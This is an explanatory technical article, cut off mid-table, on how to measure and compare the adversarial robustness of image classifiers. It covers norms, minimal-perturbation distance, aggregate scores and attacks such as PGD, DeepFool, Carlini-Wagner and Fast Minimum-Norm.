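# Measuring the smallest adversarial perturbation: untargeted and targeted attacks, and comparing binary with multiclass classifiers

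## Decision boundaries and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Its adversarial robustness is its ability to keep returning the correct label when someone deliberately makes a small change to the picture. A common measure of robustness is the distance from the original picture to the nearest altered version that gets a wrong label, with a larger distance meaning a more robust classifier.

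Robustness is hard to compare between two classifiers that have different lists of labels. Suppose that two neural networks are trained on the same photographs of dogs, cats and airplanes, one with the labels "dog" and "not dog" and the other with "dog", "cat" and "airplane". Both can be used to tell whether a photograph shows a dog, since a label of "cat" or "airplane" amounts to "not dog". *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues, 2020) poses the problem of which network does this more robustly. The usual test counts every wrong label as a failure, so a small change to a photograph that switches the label from "cat" to "airplane" counts against the three-label network, even though both labels mean "not dog". The two-label network cannot make this mistake. A worse result for the three-label network could therefore mean that it recognises dogs less reliably, or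 only that it has more ways of being wrong.

### Scores and boundaries

A neural network classifier computes a score, or logit, f_k(x) for each class k on input x and predicts the class with the highest score, ŷ(x) = argmax_k f_k(x). If the three-label network computes 2.1 for dog, 1.3 for cat and −0.4 for airplane, its label is dog. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) states the rule in terms of probabilities, which come from the softmax function. Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, giving about 0.65, 0.29 and 0.05 here. This preserves the order of the scores, so the label is the same.

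As the photograph is gradually blended into a picture of a cat, the dog score falls and the cat score rises until they tie, and past that point the label is cat. A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes from one class to another. A picture with 784 pixels is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and the boundary is a surface in that space. The two-label network has a single boundary, between dog and not dog. The three-label network can have boundaries between dog and cat, dog and airplane, and cat and airplane, but crossing the cat–airplane boundary doesn't change whether the network labels the picture a dog.

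An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, usually small, chosen to move it across a boundary into a wrong class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" for the resulting inputs and set out the minimal-perturbation problem for deep networks. Given an image and a label, they looked for the smallest change that makes the network return that label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Finding it exactly is generally intractable because the network's loss (the number that training reduces, which is large when the network is wrong) is not a convex function of the input. They therefore used an approximation, which still found worryingly small changes.

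One of their networks, a small one for handwritten digits, made no errors on its training set. Adversarial perturbations with an average root-mean-square distortion of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on that set to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the digits. So a classifier can tolerate a good deal of random noise and still be very close to a decision boundary in some direction.

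Classifiers other than deep networks also have this weakness. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces adversarial examples against linear spam filters to 2004. It also credits Biggio and colleagues with using gradient optimisation to find adversarial examples in 2013, independently of Szegedy's group.

### The size of a change

Deciding which of two changes is smaller requires a measure of size, and the literature mostly uses four: the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. (ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, but it is usually called one.) For example, one change to a greyscale picture of three pixels might raise the first pixel by 0.3, lower the second by 0.4 and leave the third alone, while another might raise all three by 0.25.

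| Norm | How to compute it | (0.3, −0.4, 0) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Number of pixels that change | 2 | 3 |
| ℓ1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | about 0.43 |
| ℓ∞ | Largest absolute change | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The uneven change is the smaller of the two in ℓ0 and ℓ1, and the larger in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. A distance therefore means little without its norm. The pixel scale matters too, since an ℓ∞ change of 8 on the 0–255 scale is 8/255, or about 0.03, on the 0–1 scale. The choice of norm also affects what an attack looks like. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) notes that perturbations go from sparse to dense between ℓ0 and ℓ∞. None of these norms matches human perception very well, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge, although they use three of them.

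With a norm in hand, the minimal perturbation distance of an input x with correct label y is

d(x, y) = min ‖δ‖_p subject to ŷ(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

where δ is the change and n the number of pixel values. In words, it is the smallest norm of any change that leaves a valid picture and gives it a label other than the correct one. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, write the condition on the label as a condition on scores. Take the score of the correct class, subtract the highest score among all the other classes, and the label is wrong once the result is negative. For the dog photograph above, the result is 2.1 − 1.3 = 0.8 before any change.

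Under the formula above, the distance is zero if the network already mislabels the picture. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, instead measure the smallest change that alters the network's own label, whether or not that label was correct. Their distance is never smaller, and it can be large on a mislabelled picture, so a network can count as robust because its mistakes are hard to change. For example, a classifier that returns "not dog" for everything is perfectly robust by their definition, since no change ever alters its label, but under the formula above its distance is zero on every picture of a dog. They acknowledge that a constant classifier is robust but useless. The definition that uses the correct label seems safer for comparing two networks that may differ in accuracy.

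### The distance for a linear model

For most networks nobody can compute d(x, y) exactly. For a linear model one can do it by hand, and the result explains much of what happens in deep networks too. A linear model has the scores f_k(x) = w_k · x + b_k, where w_k is a list of weights, one per pixel, and b_k is a constant. Let y be the correct class and t some other class. The lead of y over t is

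f_y(x) − f_t(x) = (w_y − w_t) · x + (b_y − b_t)

and adding δ to the picture changes this lead by (w_y − w_t) · δ. To reach the boundary, δ has to bring the lead down to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of length ‖δ‖₂ can lower the lead by at most ‖w_y − w_t‖₂ × ‖δ‖₂, and it achieves this when it points exactly opposite to w_y − w_t. The shortest change that uses up the whole lead therefore has the length

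(f_y(x) − f_t(x)) / ‖w_y − w_t‖₂

This is the perpendicular distance from the picture to a flat boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the formula and takes its smallest value over all the other classes t. The region where a linear model returns "dog" is a polyhedron with at most one face per competing class, and the smallest perturbation that changes the label moves the picture straight to the nearest face.

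Suppose a three-pixel picture x = (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) of a dog, and these weights and constants:

| Class | Weights | Constant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (2, 1, 0) | 0 | 1.7 |
| Cat | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Airplane | (2, −3, −3) | 2.2 | 0.7 |

Dog's score is 0.9 higher than cat's. The difference of their weights is (2, 1, −2), which has length 3, so the boundary with cat is 0.9 / 3 = 0.3 away. Dog's score is 1.0 higher than airplane's, and the difference of their weights is (0, 4, 3), which has length 5, so the boundary with airplane is 1.0 / 5 = 0.2 away. The airplane boundary is therefore closer, even though cat has the second-highest score. The smallest change that reaches it is (0, −0.16, −0.12). The result is still a valid picture, on which dog and airplane both score 1.54, and moving slightly further in the same direction changes the label to airplane. The distance to a boundary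 thus depends on how fast the scores change as well as on the scores themselves.

For other norms the numerator stays and the denominator changes. If ℓ∞ measures the perturbation, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide by the ℓ1 norm of the weight difference, which is 7 for dog and airplane, and the distance comes to about 0.14. (Where the resulting change would push a pixel outside the range from 0 to 1, the true distance is larger than the formula gives.)

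Large images are so vulnerable because the ℓ1 norm in the denominator grows with the number of pixels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of magnitude m. If every pixel changes by ε in the worse of its two directions, the score changes by εmn. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.05 and a change of 0.1 per pixel, the score changes by about 3.9, which can change the predicted class even when the original score was well away from the boundary. The paper tested this on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and a change of 0.25 per pixel raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. It also argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. However, their decision boundaries are curved, so the formula is only a local approximation and attacks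 have to search for the smallest perturbation.

### Robust accuracy, attacks and adversarial training

For a fixed budget ε, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under every perturbation of norm at most ε. An input counts toward this share exactly when its minimal perturbation distance is larger than ε, so the linear example above, with its ℓ2 distance of 0.2, counts at a budget of 0.1 but not at 0.3. At a budget of zero, robust accuracy is ordinary accuracy on unaltered pictures. In practice, evaluators cannot try every perturbation, so they report the share of inputs that stayed correctly classified under the attacks they ran. That share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower it. Pintor and colleagues list a model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, whose developers claimed a robust accuracy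 of 62.5% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. By 2021, the best evaluation had lowered that figure to 59.5%.

Evaluators usually give the attacker white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the network, including its architecture and weights. Few real attackers know this much, but NIST justifies the assumption as a way to test a system against the worst case. White-box access also lets the attacker compute gradients, which measure how much the loss rises or falls for a tiny change in each pixel.

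Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack of this kind. In the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, it starts from a random point within the budget around the original picture and repeats the step

x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇L) )

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. For ℓ∞, the projection clips each pixel separately. With a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, a pixel that began at 100 stays between 92 and 108, however many steps the attack takes. For ℓ2, the attack scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking its sign. The older fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of size ε.

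More steps make the attack stronger. On one CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues measured an accuracy of 56.1% under the single-step method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, because restarts from 100,000 random points ended at similar loss values. That evidence comes from particular networks and does not carry over to every defence. Pintor and colleagues cite a defence against which PGD-style attacks all fail in the same way because they share the same assumptions, so a network can look robust only because the attack got stuck.

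Adversarial training puts such attacks to use in training. Before each update, an attack perturbs the training pictures, and the network then learns from the perturbed versions with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

so that the weights θ minimise the average loss under the worst permitted change. Goodfellow and colleagues had already made the idea practical with their one-step attack: on handwritten digits, a network's error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with PGD is more demanding. An ordinary boundary only has to separate the training pictures from one another, whereas a robust one has to separate whole boxes of radius ε around them, and that generally takes a more complicated surface. Some of the small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way gave up and returned the same class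 for every input. Their CIFAR-10 network from 2017, the one with 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD, had 87.3% on unaltered pictures, against the 95.2% that their wide network could reach with ordinary training. NIST still counts adversarial training among the few defences that have held up, and lists the same drawbacks, lower accuracy on clean data and the expense of running an attack throughout training.

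Qian and colleagues trained both kinds of dog classifier this way, on the same pictures with different labels. The training attack on the three-label network can also make it classify a picture of a cat as an airplane, so the network has to learn to resist that too, even though this mistake doesn't affect whether it classifies the picture as a dog.

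## From single distances to a score for the whole model

A minimal perturbation distance belongs to one network and one picture. A test set has thousands of pictures, and the two-label dog network may have the larger distance on some of them and the three-label network on others. To decide which network is more robust overall, one has to reduce each list of distances to something comparable. The usual choice is the mean over the N test pictures:

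mean distance = (1/N) · Σ d(xᵢ, yᵢ)

The formula doesn't specify how to treat pictures that the network already misclassifies or pictures on which the attack fails. Either choice can change which network scores better.

### The mean and its variants

Pictures that the model mislabels count as zero in the version of the mean that Fawzi and colleagues attribute to Szegedy's group, but keep a positive distance in Fawzi and colleagues' own version. Another option is to leave these pictures out because, as Carlini and Wagner argue, attacks on a network with low accuracy would otherwise look artificially successful.

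Suppose that a network labels eight of ten pictures correctly, each at a distance of 0.5 from the nearest boundary, and that the other two lie 0.3 from the nearest boundary but on the wrong side of it. The mean is 0.40 if the mistakes count as zero, 0.46 if they count as 0.3, as in Fawzi's definition, and 0.50 if they are left out. Leaving mistakes out can give a network a better score for labelling a picture wrongly. If this network had labelled a ninth picture correctly at a distance of 0.05, its mean over correct pictures would have been 0.45 instead of 0.50. Two networks also make different mistakes, so their means would cover different pictures. Using only the pictures that both networks label correctly fixes this, but then the comparison ignores mistakes. Counting mistakes as zero avoids these problems, though accuracy on unaltered pictures should still be reported next to the mean.

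Failed attacks raise the opposite difficulty, because the pictures on which an attack finds nothing may be the most robust ones. Dropping them makes the network look weaker than it is, while counting them as infinitely far away makes the mean infinite. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports both averages for an attack that tried to turn each of 30,000 handwritten digits into each of the nine other digits. The attack succeeded in 97.1% of attempts. The average distortion was 4.02% over the successes and 4.44% over all attempts, so including the 2.9% that failed raised the average by about a tenth. Carlini and Wagner report how often an attack failed separately from how large the successful perturbations were. A failure can also mean that the attack was weak, and even a successful attack may return a larger change than necessary. A measured mean over all pictures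 is therefore at best an upper bound on the true one.

The median, the middle distance in sorted order, is less sensitive to failed attacks. If the attack fails on a tenth of the pictures, the median is the same whether those pictures are assigned a distance of 5 or infinity. The median is also roughly the budget at which robust accuracy falls to 50%. However, it doesn't measure how the distances spread out on either side, and it is zero for any network that mislabels more than half of the pictures.

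Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use a relative measure with their attack, DeepFool. They divide the size of each perturbation by the size of the picture and then average:

ρ_adv = (1/N) · Σ ‖r(xᵢ)‖₂ / ‖xᵢ‖₂

where r(x) is the perturbation that DeepFool finds. The three-pixel dog in the linear example, (0.6, 0.5, 0.4), has an ℓ2 norm of about 0.88, so its distance of 0.2 becomes 0.23. A picture half as bright at the same distance would contribute 0.46. The score thus gives dark pictures more weight, and it can rank two networks differently from the plain mean even on the same test set.

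DeepFool searches for a change in the network's own label, so mislabelled pictures again keep positive distances, which count towards the published scores. On CIFAR-10, LeNet, a small network, had a test error of 22.6% and a score of 0.030, while the more accurate Network in Network had an error of 11.5% and a score of 0.023. LeNet therefore looks about 30% more robust. If the mislabelled pictures had the same average score as the rest, counting them as zero would multiply the two scores by 0.774 and 0.885, and LeNet's lead would shrink to about 14%.

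The choice of attack matters even more. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, DeepFool gave CaffeNet a score of 0.0027 and GoogLeNet 0.0019. The fast gradient sign method gave them 0.035 and 0.047, reversing the order of the two networks. Part of this difference may come from how Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues handled failures. On some datasets the fast gradient sign method could not fool the network on every picture, however large the change, so they used the smallest ε that fooled it on 90% of them. That is closer to a 90th percentile than to a mean. Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023), in *Not So Robust After All*, restate the DeepFool score for "successful" perturbations only, but still divide by the size of the whole dataset. Taken literally, this formula counts a failed attack as a distance of zero, the value for a maximally fragile picture.

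None of these numbers indicates whether a distance is large for the task at hand. Fawzi and colleagues supply a yardstick by measuring how far apart the classes are. For each of m training pictures they find the nearest training picture of the opposite class, and then they average:

κ = (1/m) · Σᵢ min { ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖₂ : yⱼ ≠ yᵢ }

If a classifier makes no mistakes on the training pictures, its mean distance on them cannot exceed κ, the mean distance from a picture to its nearest neighbour of the other class, because replacing a picture with that neighbour always changes the label. For handwritten 4s and 5s, scaled so that every picture has an ℓ2 norm of 1, κ was 0.72. A linear support vector machine (a classifier trained to keep its boundary away from the training data) had a mean distance of 0.08, about 11% of κ. The most robust of the five classifiers tested, a nonlinear one, reached 0.32,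 or 44%. κ depends on the sample, though, because adding training pictures can only bring the nearest neighbours closer.

### The mean as an area

One alternative to a single number is to plot robust accuracy against the budget. Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed such curves as a replacement for measurements at one budget. With 𝟙[…] equal to 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, the robustness–perturbation curve is

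R(ε) = (1/N) · Σ 𝟙[dᵢ > ε]

It starts at ordinary accuracy when ε = 0, provided that mislabelled pictures have dᵢ = 0, and it can only fall from there.

The mean distance is exactly the area under this curve. To see why, take a single picture at distance d. As ε grows from zero, 𝟙[d > ε] equals 1 until ε reaches d and 0 from then on, so the area under it is a rectangle of height 1 and width d:

∫₀^∞ 𝟙[d > ε] dε = d

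Averaging both sides over the test set, and moving the finite sum inside the integral, gives

∫₀^∞ R(ε) dε = (1/N) · Σ dᵢ

A picture that the model misclassifies adds nothing to either side. Leaving such pictures out of the mean gives the same area divided by ordinary accuracy.

Stopping at a largest budget M cuts each rectangle off at M, so a picture contributes d if d is below M and M otherwise:

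∫₀^M R(ε) dε = (1/N) · Σ min(dᵢ, M)

This also keeps the mean finite when an attack fails. If the attack finds no adversarial perturbation up to size M for an image, that image's distance counts as M.

In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) study whether some groups of pictures lie closer to a decision boundary than others. They prefer counting the pictures that are "safe" at a given budget to averaging the distances. To avoid committing to one budget, they take the area under the curve of safe pictures. Each point on the curve is the number of safe, correctly classified pictures divided by the size of the whole group, so by the identity, the area is still the group's average distance, with misclassified pictures counted as zero.

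### Two models that change places

The example below has two models and five test pictures. Each model mislabels the first picture.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Distances | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.8 | 0, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Median | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Robust accuracy at budget 0.5 | 40% | 80% |
| Robust accuracy at budget 1.0 | 20% | 0% |
| Mean of min(d, 0.5) | 0.32 | 0.40 |
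| Mean of min(d, 1.0) | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Model A scores higher on the mean and at a budget of 1.0, while model B scores higher on the median and at a budget of 0.5. Model A's curve drops by 0.2 at budgets of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.8, so the area under it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.60, which equals the mean. The area under model B's curve is a single rectangle, 0.55 wide and 0.8 high, or 0.44. If the curves stop at a budget of 1.0, model A's area is also 0.44 and the models tie.

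Model A has the higher mean only because of the last picture, whose distance is 1.8. Without it, model A's mean falls to 0.30 and model B's only to about 0.41. Whether that picture should affect the mean so much depends on whether it still shows the same object after a change of 1.8. Under ℓ∞ the limit is clear, because a change of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale is enough to turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and a classifier can give that only one label. Robustness beyond such a point is of little interest, so there is good reason to cut the curve off there.

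Model B's positive distances all lie just above 0.5, as they might if its developers had trained it against perturbations of exactly that size. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, saw a milder form of this in real networks. On two greyscale image datasets, the slope of the curve changed at about the perturbation budget used in training, which they took as a possible sign of overfitting to that budget.

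### Crossing curves in real comparisons

The ranking of published networks can also depend on the chosen budget. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) compared their own model with the adversarially trained network of Mądry's group on handwritten digits. Their model learns what each digit looks like and picks the digit that best accounts for the picture. The version with black-and-white input scored lower than the Mądry network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, a customary value for this dataset, but would have scored higher at 0.35.

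Risse and colleagues tested four small CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness in different ways. The adversarially trained network was the most robust of the four at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. Its robust accuracy fell from 62% at the smallest budget to 8% at the largest, while that of a network trained with a loss function designed for robustness fell from 57% to 27%. All three budgets are within the range researchers ordinarily use. Risse and colleagues also prove that, for any two disjoint sets of budgets, one can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second. Yet 12 of the 22 adversarial robustness papers they examined, from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, reported only one budget.

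Whether two classifiers' curves cross can depend on the norm, even when both classifiers are linear and have two classes. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, going from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ multiplies all the distances of such a classifier by ‖w‖₂ / ‖w‖₁, where w is the difference between the two classes' weights. This rescales its curve without otherwise changing the shape. But the factor generally differs between classifiers, so curves that cross in one norm may not cross in the other.

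The largest recent comparison, by Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Frontiers*, covers 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet models, all built to resist attacks, on 1,000 pictures each. When they recomputed the rankings at ten budgets, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞. Some of the smaller moves may not mean much, because three of the ImageNet models are within one percentage point (about ten pictures) of each other at the usual budget of 4/255, so a tiny change can reorder them. Under ℓ∞, only one pair of curves crossed beyond the usual budget.

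To rank models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues introduce the Defense Optimality Index. For each picture they take the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves,

d*(x) = max over models f of d(x; f)

and treat these distances as those of an imaginary best model. The index of a real model is the area under its curve as a fraction of the area under the imaginary model's curve:

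DOI(f) = ∫₀^E R_f(ε) dε / ∫₀^E R*(ε) dε

where E is the budget at which the imaginary model's robust accuracy reaches zero. An index of 1 means that no other model in the pool does better on any picture. If models A and B are the whole pool, and their distances refer to the same five pictures in the same order, the best distances are 0, 0.55, 0.55, 0.6 and 1.8, with a mean of 0.70. Model A's index is 0.60 / 0.70, or about 0.86, and model B's is 0.44 / 0.70, or about 0.63.

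The area identity implies that the index is a model's mean distance, with misclassified pictures counted as zero, divided by a number that is the same for every model in the pool. The index therefore ranks models exactly as the mean distance does and is just as sensitive to a few pictures with large distances. Adding a strong new model can lower the index of every existing model but cannot change their order. Using the index avoids choosing a single budget, but giving every budget up to E equal weight is also a choice.

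Robust accuracy at a single budget and the index can rank models differently, as they do for two CIFAR-10 networks. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations had a robust accuracy of 70.3%, and the one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together had 58.9%. Their curves cross at a larger budget, and the second network has the slightly higher index, 60.4% against 59.5%. Someone who expects only small perturbations should still prefer the first network. Scionis and colleagues advise users to look at the part of the curve that matters for their application. Each index value also applies to only one norm. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest index under ℓ∞, 87.7%, has only 25.5% under ℓ1.

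### The space around a picture

All these scores start from the distance to the nearest boundary. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, object that this distance leaves out how much of the space around an input gets a different label. They study accidental changes such as sensor noise and measure the probability that a realistic random change alters the prediction.

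The distance to the nearest boundary and the chance that random noise changes the label can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. Take an input with two features and add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each. If the first classifier's boundary is a straight line at a distance of 1, the noise carries the input across it about 16% of the time. Suppose the second classifier assigns a different label only inside a small disc of radius 0.1 whose edge is 0.5 away. The noise lands in the disc only about 0.4% of the time. The second classifier is half as robust by distance, but the noise is almost forty times less likely to change its label.

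Scher and Trügler checked this on two small datasets, of iris flowers and radar measurements of the ionosphere. For each test point, they drew 10,000 random perturbations and compared the share that left the prediction unchanged with the distance to the nearest boundary. The two measures ranked the points partly differently, and their agreement depended on the assumed size of the noise. Many points were almost certain to keep their label, and for these a larger distance made hardly any difference. Model A's picture at 1.8 might be such a case, since most of its distance could be irrelevant to moderate noise.

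The objection is much weaker for a linear classifier with a single flat boundary. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the distance to the boundary determines how often the noise crosses it. Fawzi and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that random perturbations begin to change the label at a length equal to the mean adversarial distance times a factor that grows with the square root of the number of pixels. For 784 pixels, and with 1% of random directions allowed to change the label, their bounds put the factor between about 9 and 19. For their linear classifier of 4s and 5s, the values were 0.97 for random noise and 0.08 for adversarial perturbations, a factor of 12. Scher and Trügler point out that if the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, distance alone does not determine how often it crosses even a flat boundary.

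The objection holds for curved boundaries, but it concerns random noise. An attacker who knows the network can choose the direction and needs only one that works, so the small disc is as useful to him as half the plane. No change smaller than the minimal distance can make the answer wrong, and a probability under random noise cannot provide that guarantee. Estimating the probability is also impractical for photographs, because exploring the surroundings of a point in thousands of dimensions takes an enormous number of random samples. But an attack can also easily miss a small region of wrong answers, and the distance it reports is then too large.

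## How the smallest perturbation is found

The distance formula for linear models works because the correct class's lead falls at the same rate everywhere. In a deep network the rate changes from point to point, so the gradient at the original picture isn't enough to locate the boundary, and finding the smallest perturbation has no closed-form solution. Scionis and colleagues describe how attacks search for the boundary in steps, using the gradient at each point they reach.

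A successful search gives an upper bound on the distance. If an attack finds a perturbation with a norm of 0.5 that makes the label wrong, the distance is at most 0.5. Anyone can check this by running the network once on the altered picture. A failed search gives no bound, because the attack may have missed a small perturbation.

One small example is enough to compare several attacks. Suppose a network labels a one-pixel image "dog" or "not dog", and the "dog" score exceeds the "not dog" score by 0.16 − v², where v is the pixel's value. At v = 0.2 the difference is 0.12. It reaches zero at v = 0.4, so the true distance to the decision boundary is 0.2.

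### DeepFool

DeepFool treats the network as linear, works out where the boundary would then be, moves there and repeats. Let k₀ be the network's original label and xᵢ the point reached so far. For every other class k, DeepFool computes the difference in scores and the difference in gradients,

f′_k = f_k(xᵢ) − f_k₀(xᵢ) and w′_k = ∇f_k(xᵢ) − ∇f_k₀(xᵢ)

and estimates the distance to that class's boundary as |f′_k| / ‖w′_k‖₂. It picks the class with the smallest estimate and takes the step

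rᵢ = ( |f′_k| / ‖w′_k‖₂² ) · w′_k

It then recomputes everything at the new point and stops once the label changes. The perturbation is the sum of the steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply this sum by 1.02 to make sure it crosses the boundary.

On a linear model, a single step gives the exact answer apart from the extra 2%, but on the one-pixel network the step is too long. The slope of the lead at v = 0.2 is −0.4, so DeepFool estimates a distance of 0.12 / 0.4 = 0.3 and moves the pixel to 0.5. The label has changed by then, so DeepFool stops and returns about 0.31, over 50% more than the true distance. It never goes back towards the original picture or moves along the boundary to look for a nearer point.

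Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) classes it as a heuristic without guarantees. Its main advantage in 2015 was speed. On the CIFAR-10 model Network in Network, it took 1.1 seconds per picture, compared with more than 50 seconds for the method of Szegedy's group, and its average relative perturbation was slightly smaller (0.023 compared with 0.024). According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), DeepFool cannot target a class chosen in advance, which matters when scoring a multiclass network on a binary task.

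### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner turn the condition on the label into a penalty. For a chosen target class t, their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x) = max( max_{k≠t} f_k(x) − f_t(x), 0 )

The penalty g is positive while some other class scores higher than t, and zero once t scores at least as high as every other class. The weight c sets how much the penalty counts relative to the size of the change. To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, the attack sets each pixel to (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and searches over w, which can take any value.

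In the one-pixel network, c determines where the sum is smallest. With c = 0.25, the minimum is at a change of about 0.07, where the label is still "dog", because going on to the boundary would increase the distance term by more than it would reduce the penalty term. With c = 0.5 or more, the minimum is exactly on the boundary, at 0.2. A very large c would therefore do no harm here in principle, but gradient descent with a large c mainly reduces the penalty and does little to reduce the distance, so it often ends up further away than necessary. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that it always succeeded with c above 1 but produced larger perturbations.

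The attack therefore uses binary search to look for the smallest c that works, trying a smaller value after a success and a larger one after a failure. The distance at the smallest successful c was within 5% of the distance at the best c for 70% of pictures, and within 30% for 98%. The best c is only the best this search could find, so the true minimum distance may be smaller.

The search can get stuck in a local minimum, a point where every small step makes the result worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. To reduce this risk, Carlini and Wagner restart the search from several random points near the picture. They also compared seven forms of the penalty and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. Their comparison used 20 values of c for each picture and 10,000 gradient steps for each value. That is 200,000 steps per picture, which is a lot of computation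 for a large test set.

### The Fast Minimum-Norm attack

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack of Pintor and colleagues needs no penalty weight. It keeps a current radius ε and adjusts it as it goes. Let L be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so that a negative L means a wrong label. Each round starts by updating the radius:

- If the attack hasn't yet found a wrong label, it sets ε to the size of the current change plus L / ‖∇L‖, the linear estimate of the remaining distance. (For ℓ∞ the norm of the gradient is ℓ1, as in the linear formula.)
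- If the current picture has a wrong label, it shrinks ε to ε(1 − γ), or to the smallest successful size so far if that is smaller.
- If it found a wrong label earlier but the current picture has the correct label again, it expands ε to ε(1 + γ).

The attack then takes one gradient step to reduce L and projects the result back to within the radius and the pixel range. The fraction γ shrinks over the run, so the radius oscillates less around the distance to the boundary. The attack returns the smallest successful change it found.

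On the one-pixel network, the initial radius is 0.3, the same as DeepFool's step. If γ is 0.1 and every gradient step reaches the edge of the radius, the pixel crosses the boundary and the radius shrinks to 0.27, 0.243, 0.219 and 0.197. At 0.197 the label is "dog" again, so the radius grows to 0.217, and with a smaller γ it settles close to 0.2. This attack keeps searching for a smaller perturbation after its first success, which is where DeepFool stopped.

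The attack can still settle at the wrong boundary, even for a linear model. In the linear example, the three-pixel dog is 0.3 from the boundary with cat but only 0.2 from the boundary with airplane. Cat has the second-highest score, so L is dog's lead over cat, and following its gradient moves the image straight to the cat boundary. This increases dog's lead over airplane from 1.0 to 1.2, so cat remains the runner-up. The attack then shrinks and expands its radius around 0.3, and its answer is 50% too large. A random restart or a run aimed at airplane may correct the error. DeepFool finds 0.2 at once because it compares the boundaries of all the classes before moving. The error can't happen on a two-label network, which has only one other label.

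In tests on 1,000 pictures per dataset, Pintor and colleagues found that their attack beat earlier ones under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ and did about as well as the best under ℓ2. One of the attacks they compared it with was the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which moves along the decision boundary towards the point closest to the original picture. FAB needs fairly few steps, but each involves an optimisation problem that takes a relatively large amount of computation. It also searches locally, so the point it finds can depend on where on the boundary it starts.

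### Bisection with a fixed-budget attack

Projected gradient descent and other fixed-budget attacks only test whether they can change the label within a given budget. To estimate the smallest perturbation, an evaluator can run the attack repeatedly in a binary search over budgets, each time testing the midpoint between the largest budget at which it failed and the smallest at which it succeeded. This works because a perturbation that fits within one budget also fits within every larger one.

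For example, suppose a photograph has a true distance of 0.23, which the evaluator doesn't know, and the attack succeeds at a budget of 0.8. If the attack always finds a perturbation when one exists within the budget, bisection goes as follows.

| Run | Budget | Result | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | success | 0 to 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | failure | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | success | 0.2 to 0.3 |
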